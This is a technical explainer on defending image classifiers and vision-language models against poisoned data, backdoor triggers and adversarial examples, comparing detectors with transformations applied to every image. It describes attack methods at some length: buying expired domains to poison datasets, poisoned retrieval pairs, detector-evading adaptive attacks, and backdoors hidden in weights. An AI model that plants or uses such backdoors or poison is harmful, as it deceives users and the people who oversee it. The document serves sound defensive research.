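# Universal Pre-processing Defences for Images Without a Reliable Detector of Poisoned Data

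## Poisoned images and the choices open to a defender

An image classifier trains on labelled photographs. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, trains on millions of captioned images and may also retrieve images from a database when answering a question. Much of this data comes from the open web, with no guarantee that it is trustworthy, so an attacker can plant or alter images to make the system misbehave.

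One family of defences applies a transformation, such as JPEG compression, shrinking or redrawing by a generative model, to every image without trying to find the poisoned ones. The defender hopes that the transformation will remove the attacker's changes. The step is called purification when it aims to remove a manipulation and restore the image, usually with a generative model. Transforming every image, known as a blanket transformation, needs no detector, but every clean image loses some detail and takes some computing time. A selective transformation is applied only to the images that a detector flags.

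### One image on its way through the system

Many large image datasets store only the web address and caption of each picture, and each user downloads the pictures afresh. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how an attacker can exploit the gap between the recording and the download. When a domain name lapses, anyone may buy it and decide what picture the old address returns. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images. The recorded caption stays the same, so an attacker who wants a network to learn that a certain stop sign means "speed limit" buys an address already captioned that way and serves the stop sign there. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes an easier method, which is to put corrupted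 pictures on the web and wait for bots to collect them.

The defender can first act when the image reaches storage. If the maintainer has published a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint that changes when the file changes), the downloader can discard any picture that no longer matches. This stops the swapped speed-limit sign, but it also discards every picture that a webmaster has innocently cropped or re-encoded. Of the 3.3 million images in the 2018 Conceptual Captions set, Carlini and colleagues found 2.9 million still online in 2023, of which only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Deleting the mismatches would have removed 1.8 million pictures, presumably almost all of them harmless. A hash also doesn't help against an image that was already poisoned when the maintainer first saw it.

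Next the software decodes the file and shrinks it to the size that the network accepts. Attackers can exploit this step. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) covers the camouflage attack, in which the attacker builds an image whose visible content changes dramatically when it is scaled. A person who checks the stored file therefore doesn't see what the network receives, so a careful defender inspects the resized copy. Since every image passes through this step, it is also a natural place to apply a transformation.

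The image then goes into training or into a retrieval database. In training, the network adjusts its weights to fit the image and its label, and the defender can still search the training set for odd samples or change the training procedure. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system stores image-text pairs, fetches the closest matches to a user's question and gives them to the model as context, without changing the model's weights. A planted pair takes effect whenever the system fetches it.

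The last stage is use, when the finished model receives images from users, cameras and web pages. An attacker can alter these images too, and the defender can screen or transform each one on arrival. Sometimes this is the only stage at which the defender can act. If an outside firm trains the model, that firm may be the attacker, and Guo and colleagues note that the customer can then examine only the finished model and its inputs and outputs.

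### Three kinds of manipulated image

A *poisoned image* is one that an attacker has planted or altered in a training set or retrieval database so that the system built on it misbehaves. In a retrieval example from *Poisoned-MRAG* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a user submits a photograph of the White House and asks which building it shows, and planted image-text pairs lead the model to answer "Buckingham Palace". The attack succeeded up to 98% of the time with five planted pairs per targeted question in a database of 481,782 pairs.

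An *image carrying a backdoor trigger* reaches the model later, when it is in use. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour planted in a model, and the trigger is the pattern in an input that sets it off. In the best-known early demonstration, BadNets, a stop sign with a sunflower sticker was classified as a speed-limit sign. The model otherwise behaves normally, which makes a backdoor hard to notice. Guo and colleagues report that, on handwritten digits, the same attack worked on more than 99% of triggered images while accuracy on ordinary images fell by 0.17%. The attacker must both poison the training images and later show the model the trigger. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) write in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data.

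An *adversarial example* is an image altered at the time of use so that an already trained model makes a mistake. This differs from poisoning because the attacker never touches the training set or the database. In one test in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model shops on a web page with five products, and the attacker perturbs the photo of a wrong product until the model picks it. "Manipulated image" here covers all three kinds.

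Much of what researchers know about detectors and purifiers comes from adversarial examples, typically faint perturbations of small images fed to a classifier. These results carry over best when the poison is also a faint, precisely computed pixel pattern. Liu and colleagues tested purification on two versions of their attack. It worked well on the "clean-label" version, in which the image and its text agree and the attacker hides the manipulation in an optimised perturbation of the image. It did little against the "dirty-label" version, in which the image and text do not match, probably because the falsehood is in the text, which no image transformation changes.

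Purifiers work poorly against large or meaningful triggers. One face-recognition attack in Guo and colleagues' survey uses a pair of black-framed glasses, and a purifier strong enough to remove those would also ruin many clean portraits. Someone who crafts an adversarial example can tune it against a finished model, whereas a poisoner has to guess how a future training run will go. But the poisoner needs only enough of the planted images to survive the transformation, not all of them. The damage to clean images also depends on the setting. Lin and colleagues found that a purifier reduced a model's accuracy in reading text from photographs by 4.0 percentage points, but by 35.7 points when they ran it at the small fixed size customary in classifier work.

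### Detectors and the four options

People use the word "detector" for two different tools. A detector of manipulated images classifies each image as manipulated or clean. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes several. Activation Clustering groups the network's internal responses to the training images of each class and flags small, tight groups. STRIP perturbs each live input in many ways and flags it if the prediction hardly changes, since a trigger tends to force the same prediction whatever else is in the image.

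A detector of backdoored models tests whether a trained network has a backdoor. Neural Cleanse, for example, searches for the smallest change to an input that forces a given label, and treats an abnormally small change as a sign of a backdoor. A positive result is a good reason not to deploy the model. It does not identify which of ten million training images to treat, though the reconstructed trigger may give the defender a pattern to look for. Such a detector would find nothing in the White House case, because the model is sound and the poison is in the database.

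So a defender who wants to treat some images and spare others needs the image detector. With or without one, there are four things to do:

- **Do nothing**, and accept whatever harm follows.
- **Delete flagged images**, or reject them if they arrive as live inputs.
- **Transform flagged images** and leave the rest alone.
- **Transform all images**, without asking which are bad.

Guo and colleagues list the last three as responses to triggered inputs, and warn that a defender who always processes the input must not degrade it too much. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, explain the case for always processing the input. The user does not know what the trigger looks like or where it is, so cannot edit it out, but can disturb it by flipping or shrinking the whole image.

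A small example fixes the vocabulary. Ten photographs of road signs reach a classifier. Eight are clean and two carry a trigger that should turn any sign into "speed limit". The *prevalence*, p, is the share of images that are manipulated, here 20%. With no defence the classifier reads seven of the eight clean images correctly, a *clean accuracy* of 87.5%, and obeys the trigger both times, an *attack success rate* of 100%. (Neither triggered photograph shows a real speed-limit sign. Evaluators leave those out, since the right answer would count as a success for the attacker.)

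Now suppose a detector flags three images, one triggered and two clean. Its *true positive rate*, t, is the share of manipulated images that it flags, here one of two, or 50%. Its *false positive rate*, f, is the share of clean images that it flags, here two of eight, or 25%. Some authors give the true negative rate instead, which is 1 − f. The options then look like this.

| Option | Clean images deleted or transformed | Triggered images that reach the classifier untouched |
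|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 of 8 | 2 of 2 |
| Delete flagged images | 2 of 8 (deleted) | 1 of 2 |
| Transform flagged images | 2 of 8 (transformed) | 1 of 2 |
| Transform all images | 8 of 8 (transformed) | 0 of 2 |

Suppose the defender transforms all ten images. The classifier now reads six of the eight clean images correctly, and one of the two triggers still works. Clean accuracy has dropped from 87.5% to 75%, so the *clean cost*, c, which is the performance lost on unmanipulated images because of the defence, is 12.5 percentage points. The attack success rate has dropped to 50%. Weighing these changes against each other requires two more quantities: the *harm*, h, which is the loss caused by one untreated manipulated image, and the *residual share*, r, which is the fraction of that loss that remains after the transformation, here one half. Whether the transformation is worthwhile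 depends on h, which accuracy tables don't include.

### The argument for treating everything

The case for a blanket transformation, and the complaint about it, come down to a short argument:

1. The transformation harms clean images.
2. Clean images are nearly all of the images.
3. Treating only the manipulated images requires finding them.
4. Nobody can find them reliably.
5. So the defender either pays on everything or stays exposed.

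Statements 1, 2 and 4 are empirical, and each can be false in a particular case. Statement 3 is close to true by definition, although "finding" can be crude. For example, a defender who transforms every image from unknown websites but leaves the company's own photographs unchanged is sorting images by source, without judging them individually.

The harm to clean images varies widely. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs, Li and colleagues found that shrinking and padding every image lowered one network's clean accuracy from 91.9% to 87.6%, while a mirror flip lowered it only to 91.0%. Lin and colleagues tested a purifier called DiffCAP and could not distinguish its effect on text reading from zero. Where the harm is that small, it is a much weaker objection to processing every image.

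Clean images are usually the overwhelming majority, because attackers can do a lot of damage by poisoning only a few. However, Goldblum and colleagues cite work on perturbing every image in a released dataset so that nobody can train a useful model on it, which leaves no clean images for a defender to leave untouched.

The case for universal pre-processing depends mostly on the claim that poisoned images can't be reliably detected. Detection has a poor record against adversarial examples. Vassilev and colleagues recount how two researchers bypassed ten published detection methods, and cite a later result that detecting adversarial examples is as difficult as building a defence against them. These findings don't settle whether poisoned training images can be detected, since a defender has time to compare those images with one another. According to Abbasi and colleagues, many of the classical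 tools do well against a visible patch that the attacker reuses, but struggle when the trigger changes from image to image. Reliability is also a matter of degree, and a detector that misses some poison may still be worth having if pre-processing every image has serious enough drawbacks.

The argument also assumes that the transformation works. Li and colleagues' mirror flip cut the success rate of the BadNets attack from 100% to 1.1%. Against another attack, whose trigger happened to be symmetrical, the success rate stayed at 95.7%, because flipping a symmetrical pattern leaves it unchanged. In an *adaptive attack*, which is designed with knowledge of the defence, the attacker picks such a trigger on purpose. A defender who flips every image then accepts the drawbacks of flipping for all of them and is still exposed to the attack.

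## Judging whether a detector is good enough

Every detector makes mistakes, so mistakes alone don't justify transforming every image. The acceptable number depends on how rare poisoned images are, how much damage each one does, and how much the transformation degrades a clean image.

### The expected loss per image

The quantities from the road-sign example are enough to compare the options. The clean cost c now has to be a loss per clean image in the same unit as the harm h, such as money or misread images. If a transformation lowers accuracy by 2 percentage points, for example, it costs 0.02 misread images for each clean image. For an image drawn at random, the expected losses are:

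| Option | Expected loss per image |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | ph |
| Transform all images | (1 − p)c + prh |
| Transform flagged images | (1 − p)fc + p[trh + (1 − t)h] |

In the last row, a clean image causes a loss of c only if the detector flags it by mistake, which happens with probability f. A manipulated image causes a loss of rh if the detector catches it and the full h if the detector misses it.

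Subtracting one row from another gives two conditions. Selective transformation beats blanket transformation when

(1 − p)(1 − f)c > p(1 − t)(1 − r)h.

The left side is the clean cost saved on images that the detector correctly left alone. The right side is the harm that the transformation would have prevented on the images that the detector missed. Selective transformation beats doing nothing when

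pt(1 − r)h > (1 − p)fc,

that is, when the harm prevented on the caught images exceeds the cost of the false alarms.

Doing nothing and transforming every image are extreme cases of selective transformation. The third row of the table becomes the second if the detector flags every image (t = f = 1), and the first if it flags none (t = f = 0). Most detectors give each image a score, and the defender chooses the score above which to flag it. Lowering this threshold raises both t and f, which moves the defence from transforming nothing towards transforming everything.

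Harm can be expressed as a multiple of the clean cost, h/c. Blanket transformation breaks even with doing nothing when h/c equals K = (1 − p)/[p(1 − r)]. Selective transformation is the best of the three options when h/c lies between K × f/t and K × (1 − f)/(1 − t). This band exists whenever t is greater than f. The ratio of its upper end to its lower end is t(1 − f)/[f(1 − t)], which does not depend on p or r. This is useful because a defender seldom knows how many images an attacker has poisoned. A wrong guess about p moves the band up or down but does not change this ratio.

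### A million images with a hundred poisoned

Suppose an attacker has poisoned 100 of one million images, and the defender has a detector with t = 0.9 and f = 0.01. It flags 90 of the 100 poisoned images and 9,999 of the 999,900 clean ones. Fewer than 1% of the 10,089 flagged images are poisoned. Even a 1% error rate on clean images produces far more false alarms than correct flags, because there are 9,999 clean images for each poisoned one.

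A reviewer checking the flagged images by hand would look through about 112 for each poisoned one, and would probably not recognise a faint perturbation. Deleting the flagged images may also be a poor choice, since it removes 9,999 good ones. In a retrieval database, one of those might be the only picture that answers a user's question. False alarms matter much less for selective transformation, because the 9,999 clean images stay in the collection, slightly degraded, and the other 989,901 clean images are untouched.

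With r = 0.2, the total losses for three levels of harm, in multiples of c, are:

| Harm from one untreated poisoned image | Do nothing | Transform all | Transform flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,001,900 | 12,799 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,199,900 | 289,999 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 20,999,900 | 28,009,999 |

Doing nothing is best in the first row, selective transformation in the second and blanket transformation in the third. More generally, doing nothing is best when h/c is below about 139, and transforming every image is best when it is above about 123,700. The mirror flip that Li and colleagues tested lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, which is 0.009 more misread images per clean image. For that flip, selective transformation is best if one untreated poisoned image does as much damage as between 1.25 and about 1,100 misread images.

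A much worse detector can still be useful. With t = 0.1, it misses nine out of ten poisoned images, but selective transformation is still the best option when h/c is between about 1,250 and 13,750. As t falls further, the two limits approach K, which is about 12,500 here. They meet when t = f, where the detector flags poisoned images no more often than clean ones and so does no better than random selection.

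Computing time changes these limits. Let g be the loss per image from the time taken to run the detector, and k the loss per image from the time taken to run the transformation. Blanket transformation adds k to the loss per image. Selective transformation adds g plus k times the share of images flagged, which is about 1% in the example. Selective transformation therefore saves computing time if g is less than about 99% of k. This is easy to achieve if the transformation is a diffusion model and hard if it is JPEG compression, which takes very little time. The detector also has to run on every image, poisoned or not. Even if g is only a hundredth of c and the transformation takes no time, running the detector on a million images adds 10,000c to the total loss. This is as much as all the false alarms add, and it doubles the lower limit from about 139 to about 278.

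A defender therefore needs more than evidence of the detector's mistakes to justify treating every image. The harm may be so great, or the transformation may have so little downside, that h/c lies above the band. Otherwise, the argument can succeed in two main ways. An attacker may be able to push t down to f, or a few surviving poisoned images may do nearly as much damage as all of them, in which case harm does not add up image by image as the formulas assume.

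### Attackers who know the detector

A detector's true positive rate, t, depends on the attacker. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detection methods from seven papers. They considered an attacker who is unaware of the detector, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows how the defender built it but has no copy of it.

One of the ten methods adds an extra class, "adversarial", to the classifier and trains the network on attacked images with that label. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of attacks by an attacker who did not know about the detector. To test an informed attacker, Carlini and Wagner ran their usual search for a small perturbation against the retrained network, looking for an image that it would put in the attacker's chosen class rather than the "adversarial" one. The search succeeded every time, and the average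 perturbation grew by only about 10%.

On CIFAR-10, the method was weak even against the unaware attacker, flagging 40% of the clean images to catch 70% of the attacks. In the million-image example, a detector with those rates would still make selective transformation the best option when h/c is between about 7,100 and 25,000. The informed attacker removes that advantage. Five of the ten methods made the classifier no more robust against attacks tailored to them, three made it only slightly more robust, and two helped only on simple datasets.

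Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gave a general reason to be sceptical about finding a better detector than those. He proved that anyone with a robust detector could use it to construct a robust classifier, which researchers had been struggling to build for years.

The proof is short. Choose a way of measuring the distance between two images, such as the largest change to any pixel, and a distance e. A detector in Tramèr's sense is a classifier that may also reject an image. It is robust on a photograph x if it classifies x correctly and, for every altered version within distance e of x, either rejects the image or still gives the right label. The new classifier is not allowed to reject anything. It receives an altered image z, at most e/2 away from x, and works as follows:

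1. Run the detector on z. If the detector accepts z, output the label it gives.
2. If the detector rejects z, search among all the images within e/2 of z for one that the detector accepts, and output the label of that image.

The search in step 2 cannot fail, because x itself is within e/2 of z and the detector accepts x. The search may find a different image first, but any image within e/2 of z is at most e/2 + e/2 = e away from x. The detector is robust up to distance e, so it correctly labels any image it accepts within that distance. The same reasoning covers step 1, so the classifier correctly labels every image altered by up to e/2. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

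Nobody could run this classifier in practice, because step 2 searches an enormous number of images, but it needs no more training data than the detector did. Tramèr argues that this makes the result informative, because robust classification appears to be limited by a lack of data, and researchers know of no way to compensate with more computation. A claim about a detector at distance e should then be about as surprising as the same claim about a classifier at distance e/2.

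He applied this test to 14 published detectors, and for 12 of them the reported results implied a classifier far better than any that existed. One detector for CIFAR-10 had a claimed robust accuracy of 75% at a distance of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 1.45. The best known classifier reached 30% at that distance. Most of the 14 papers had tested their detectors only on a fixed set of attacks, which is a more likely explanation for the high figures than 12 breakthroughs in classification.

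The same test applies to the detector in the million-image example. Suppose its rates of t = 0.9 and f = 0.01 held on CIFAR-10 against every perturbation that changes each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255, and that the classifier misread 5% of clean images. Adding the 10% of attacks missed, the 1% of false alarms and the 5% of misread images gives a robust accuracy of at least 84%. The best classifier Tramèr could cite for perturbations half that size reached 79%. So even with a 10% miss rate, this detector would have been a remarkable result in 2022 if its rates had held against informed attackers.

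The theorem does not show that detection is impossible. Tramèr allows that a detector's reported results may be correct, in which case its inventors have also found a much better way to classify. Detection is also easier than classification by a factor of two in distance. Among defences with a mathematical guarantee, he found a classifier with 39% robust accuracy at 4 steps out of 255 and a detector with 37% at 8 steps. The definition of robustness is also demanding, because it requires the detector to handle every alteration within the distance. A detector that catches most current attacks could fail that definition and still be well worth running.

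The proof also depends on the triangle inequality, the rule that two steps of length e/2 cannot take you further than e. The size of a sticker, measured as a block of adjoining pixels, does not satisfy that rule, so the theorem does not cover attacks like the sunflower on the stop sign. It does not cover poisoned training images either, because it concerns an image that is given to a trained model and has a correct label to recover.

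### Clean images that look attacked

The false positive rate also depends on the clean images used to measure it. Researchers often use tidy test sets, but the images a real system receives have been through phones, messaging apps and websites, many of which compress them as JPEG files.

Kim, Kim and Woo (2026) ran into this problem at a deepfake competition. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* describes how they generated 1,002 fake faces and perturbed them so that deepfake classifiers would judge them to be real. They then tried to build a detector to tell perturbed images from unperturbed ones.

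One of their methods smooths the image with a small median filter and measures how much a deepfake classifier's output changes. Smoothing tends to weaken a perturbation aimed at the classifier, so the output should change more for an attacked image than for a clean one. The team evaluated the method by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

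With one classifier, the method reached an AUROC of 0.997 at distinguishing images attacked specifically to fool that classifier from unperturbed fakes. The AUROC fell to 0.834 with the same classifier when the clean images were real photographs compressed as JPEGs at quality 80, a common setting. But the team intended to use two classifiers together, and that combination reached only 0.530 against the JPEG photographs, barely better than guessing. The fall from 0.997 to 0.530 therefore comes from changing both the clean images and the classifiers.

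Another of their methods cropped each image in three ways and recorded how eight classifiers responded. In trials it reached an AUROC of 0.981. On real images from the competition's test set, its false positive rate ranged from 6.7% for images the team judged to be lightly compressed to 87.2% for the most heavily compressed. At 6.7%, the defender with a million images would transform about 67,000 clean ones by mistake. At 87.2%, the defender would transform most clean images anyway, and would have to run the detector as well.

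Kim and colleagues combined several filters to separate attacked images from quality-80 JPEGs with an AUROC of 0.998, but the method has to be refitted for each classifier and each new source of images. They also found a single classifier, EFFORT, that worked on uncompressed images from four sources, with AUROCs from 0.81 to 0.98. Compressing the images at quality 80 lowered the AUROCs to between 0.58 and 0.79, and at quality 70 or below, none of the filter combinations they tried on EFFORT gave a usable signal.

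Small trials can also mislead. A method based on the classifier's internal features scored 1.000 on a pilot with 100 images of each type. When the team refitted it for the full test set of 24,404 images, it caught none of their own 1,002 attacked images. A defender should therefore measure f on a sample of the actual collection, with its compression intact. AUROC alone is a poor substitute because it averages over all thresholds, while the owner of a million images mostly cares how much the detector catches when f is 1% or less.

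### Finding poison in a training set

A training set gives the defender more information than a single live image does. *UltraClean* (Zhao and Lao, 2023) uses this information to rank training images by suspicion. It first trains a model on the whole suspect set, including the poisoned images. It then makes two denoised copies of each image with standard filters, runs the original and the copies through the model, and adds up the differences between the outputs to get a score. A trigger adds noise that the model amplifies, so poisoned images tend to score higher. The method then deletes a fixed share of the set, starting with the highest-scoring images, and trains a new model on the rest.

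They planted 400 poisoned images in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, so this test is close to a real version of the worked example. The table gives their results for three "clean-label" attacks, in which the labels of the poisoned images look correct. The third dataset, GTSRB, consists of images of German road signs.

| Attack and dataset | Images deleted | Poisoned images caught | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
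|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden trigger, ImageNet | 0% | 0% | 48.0% | 50.3% |
| | 1% | 57.3% | 9.2% | 50.1% |
| | 4% | 83.5% | 0.0% | 50.1% |
| Label-consistent, CIFAR-10 | 0% | 0% | 100.0% | 87.7% |
| | 10% | 88.8% | 75.0% | 87.3% |
| | 20% | 94.7% | 52.9% | 86.7% |
| | 30% | 97.4% | 1.6% | 85.0% |
| Sinusoidal signal, GTSRB | 0% | 0% | 51.5% | 95.5% |
| | 10% | 9.5% | 40.1% | 96.5% |
| | 30% | 39.9% | 1.9% | 88.5% |

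The ImageNet result shows that a detector can be useful even when most of its flags are false alarms. Deleting the top 4% removed tens of thousands of clean images to catch 334 poisoned ones, so again fewer than 1% of the flagged images were poisoned. Yet the attack stopped working, and accuracy fell by only 0.17 percentage points. Large training sets often contain so many similar pictures that losing a few per cent hardly matters, and curators already drop many clean images when they remove exact duplicates. In another test, Zhao and Lao deleted 30% of a training set that contained no poison, and accuracy fell from 85.97% to 85.89%.

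The same paper also tested denoising every image, and in this test the two filters were far more useful for finding the poison than for removing it. On a training set poisoned with BadNets, the attack succeeded 100% of the time without a defence and about 90% of the time after every image was denoised. Ranking the images with the same filters and deleting the worst 30% cut the success rate to 0.8%, with about the same accuracy on clean images.

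The road-sign results are much less encouraging. Deleting 10% of the images caught 9.5% of the poison, which is no better than deleting at random. Even at 30%, the detector was only slightly better than chance, and the low attack success rate came with a drop of 7 percentage points in accuracy. Zhao and Lao also tested attackers who made the CIFAR-10 poison fainter to avoid detection. The detector caught between 71% and 89% of this poison, and the attack succeeded between 22% and 48% of the time. These attackers did not tune their images against the suspicion score itself, though an informed attacker would.

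The table also shows that the harm from an attack may not be proportional to the number of poisoned images left in the data. On ImageNet, the detector missed about 170 of the 400 poisoned images when it deleted 1% of the data, yet the attack lost most of its effect. On CIFAR-10, deleting 20% left only about 107 of some 2,000 poisoned images, but the attack still worked more than half the time. It collapsed when the number left fell from 107 to 52. Catching 90% of the poisoned images does little against an attack like this unless the detector also catches the last few per cent.

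This can favour blanket transformation. Suppose r = 0.2 in the million-image example, so a fifth of the transformed poisoned images still work. Blanket transformation leaves about 20 working images out of 100. Selective transformation leaves 28: the 10 that the detector missed and 18 that still work after being transformed. If the backdoor needs 25 working images to take hold, only blanket transformation prevents it. But if it needs only 10, neither option is good enough, and the defender would transform a million images without preventing the backdoor. So a low threshold supports blanket transformation only if the transformation destroys nearly all of the poison.

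A backdoor attack can need very little poisoned data. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model, though that number should not be carried over to images. For images, *IU* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) planted a backdoor for every one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes at once, using faint triggers designed so that similar classes reinforce each other's triggers. With only two poisoned images per class, or 0.16% of the training set, the attack succeeded 72% of the time, and accuracy on clean images did not change. By comparison, Zhao and Lao's ImageNet attack put all 400 poisoned images into a single class, and each ImageNet class has only about 1,300 images.

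Existing detectors did badly against this attack. The table shows AUROCs for three that examine individual images.

| Detector | 2 poisoned images per class (0.16%) | 5 per class (0.39%) | 8 per class (0.62%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| SCALE-UP | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| IBD-PSC | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

A value below 0.5 means that the manipulated images tended to look less suspicious than the clean ones. At most thresholds, t would be smaller than f, and a defender would do better to choose at random which images to treat. IBD-PSC had some success at higher poisoning rates but failed completely at the lowest. BARBIE and MM-BD, which test the model instead of individual images, classified all the backdoored models as clean.

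This evidence is limited. The people who invented the attack also ran the detectors. All three image detectors assess a picture by how the trained model responds to it, and none compares the training images with each other. The attack also transferred poorly to a vision transformer, a different type of network, where it succeeded only 5% of the time with two images per class, though this rose to 75% with eight. Still, at very low poison rates, a defender would have to improve on these results before trusting a detector of this type.

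### What undetectable backdoors do and do not rule out

Several researchers have proved that a network's supplier can plant a backdoor that detectors of backdoored models cannot find. These proofs do not settle whether poisoned data can be detected.

Goldwasser and colleagues gave early proofs in 2022 that a supplier can plant an undetectable backdoor in a neural network. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) describes two of their constructions. The first works for any network, provided the customer can only send it inputs and see the outputs. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the customer cannot feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored network and the honest one differ. The second remains undetectable when the customer can read all the weights, but it applies only to certain very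 simple networks. Kalavasis and colleagues extended this stronger guarantee to any network that the supplier obfuscates before release, which means rewriting it so that it computes the same function but nobody can work out how. They describe their constructions as purely theoretical.

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, applied the idea to ordinary image classifiers. Their attacker adds a weak signal along a secret direction to some of the weights in a trained network's last layers, then covers it with random noise. To detect the backdoor, the customer would have to tell these weights from those of a clean network with only the noise added. The paper proves that this is at least as hard as a well-known statistical problem, finding a slight excess of variation along an unknown direction in high-dimensional data. Researchers believe that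 no efficient method can solve that problem when the signal is weak enough. In tests on CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked more than 93% of the time, and the networks lost 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points of accuracy on clean images. Three existing detectors of backdoored models performed close to chance.

If the assumption holds, a clean result from a model detector would give very little assurance to someone who buys or downloads a model from such a supplier. Choudhary and colleagues conclude that defenders should work on neutralising backdoors without first finding them. The proof has no direct bearing on someone who trains a model from scratch on a folder of suspect images, because the attacker in that case never touches the weights and has to leave the poison in the images, where the defender can examine it.

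The proof doesn't rule out detecting the trigger when it arrives. Choudhary and colleagues' attacker adds the same small pattern to every image meant to set off the backdoor. A defender who sees many such images might in principle notice the shared pattern, even though the backdoor can't be detected from the weights. Whether that works in practice has to be tested on images, and the results could differ between triggers.

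### Detectors for a known tool

The best detection results come from cases where the defender knows which tool made the poison. The clearest example involves Glaze and Nightshade, which artists use to protect their work from companies that train image generators on it without permission. Both tools add faint perturbations to a picture before the artist publishes it. According to the University of Cambridge (2025), Glaze makes it harder for a model to extract an artist's style, while Nightshade goes further and leads the model to associate the style with unrelated concepts. Nightshade images are therefore poisoned, but the usual roles are reversed because the artist is the poisoner and the "defender" is whoever wants to train on the pictures.

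*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi et al., 2025) showed how weak this protection is against someone who studies the tool. Because the tools are widely available, anyone can run them on clean images to produce as many poisoned examples as they like, each paired with its clean original. LightShed learns from these pairs what the perturbations look like. It can then flag an altered image and remove the perturbation, so it combines a detector with a selective transformation. In tests on Nightshade, it flagged 99.98% of poisoned images and no clean ones.

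With rates like these, there is almost no reason to transform every image. In the million-image example, with r = 0.2, a detector with t = 0.9998 and no false alarms would make selective transformation better than blanket transformation until one poisoned image did over 60 million times as much damage as the transformation does to a clean image. However, a test without false alarms shows only that they are rare. A detector that raises none on 10,000 clean images could plausibly have an actual false positive rate as high as 0.03%, or about 300 images in a million, which would still be excellent for this purpose.

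The weakness of the approach is its dependence on examples. Foerster and colleagues report that a single LightShed model can recognise the perturbations of several tools. But an attacker who writes a private tool gives the defender no pairs to learn from, and one who has a copy of the detector can keep adjusting the poison until it passes. A defender can reasonably rely on such a detector for poison from public tools, but should not assume that it will catch any other poison.

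## Choosing a transformation and setting its strength

A defender who transforms images, whether all of them or only the flagged ones, has to choose a transformation and how strongly to apply it. Transformations differ in which manipulations they break and which real details they destroy. Stronger settings generally remove more of the manipulation but also more of the real detail.

### JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction

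Both methods work by rounding. *Countering Adversarial Examples*, by Zhang and Gao, describes the steps of JPEG. The software converts the image from red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two colour channels, and cuts each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels. It then rewrites each block as a weighted sum of 64 wave patterns, which range from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard. The weights are called frequency coefficients. The software divides each coefficient by a number called the quantisation step, rounds the result to a whole number and stores it. To display the image, it multiplies the stored number by the step.

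With a quantisation step of 10, a coefficient of 13 is divided to give 1.3, which rounds to 1, so the coefficient comes back as 10. If an attacker has raised it to 14.9, it still comes back as 10, and the perturbation is gone. But if the attacker has raised it to 15.1, the quotient rounds to 2 and the coefficient comes back as 20, so quantisation has turned a change of 2.1 into a change of 10.

Whether a perturbation survives depends on where the original coefficient lay between two rounding boundaries, here 5 and 15. The attacker could have lowered this coefficient by almost 8 without any effect. In most photographs the coefficients for fine detail are close to zero, the middle of a rounding interval, so a step of 10 erases any change smaller than 5. JPEG also uses larger steps for fine patterns than for coarse ones. It therefore works best against faint, fine-grained perturbations, but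 it also destroys real detail of the same kind, such as skin texture or small print. A sticker survives because it changes the coefficients by far more than one step.

The quality setting controls the strength, and a lower quality means larger rounding steps. Even a very low quality may not be enough. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) cites an experiment in which a quality of 10 out of 100 corrected at most 30% of the misclassifications caused by a simple attack. The standard steps are also designed for human vision rather than for classifiers. Zhang and Gao skipped the colour conversion and rounded the red, green and blue channels directly. With steps above 20, this kept accuracy on clean images higher and let the classifier label nearly twice as many attacked images correctly.

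Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel value. For a value v between 0 and 1 and a depth of i bits, the new value is round(v × (2^i − 1)) / (2^i − 1). At 4 bits, each colour channel has 16 levels, spaced 17 apart on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A perturbation of 8 disappears if the pixel still rounds to the same level, and otherwise becomes a change of 17. The rounding also breaks soft shading into bands. Xu and colleagues could hardly see a difference between 8 and 4 bits per channel, but saw damage to colour images below 4 bits. The method is weak against attacks that change a few pixels drastically, since a pixel changed from black to white stays white after rounding.

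### Shrinking, padding and added noise

Li and colleagues proposed ShrinkPad, which shrinks the image by a few pixels and places it at a random position on a black background of the original size. This moves the trigger and slightly blurs it. They had found that a backdoor can depend heavily on the trigger's exact position. When they moved a 3 × 3 square trigger by two or three pixels, the success rate of the BadNets attack fell from 100% to below 50%.

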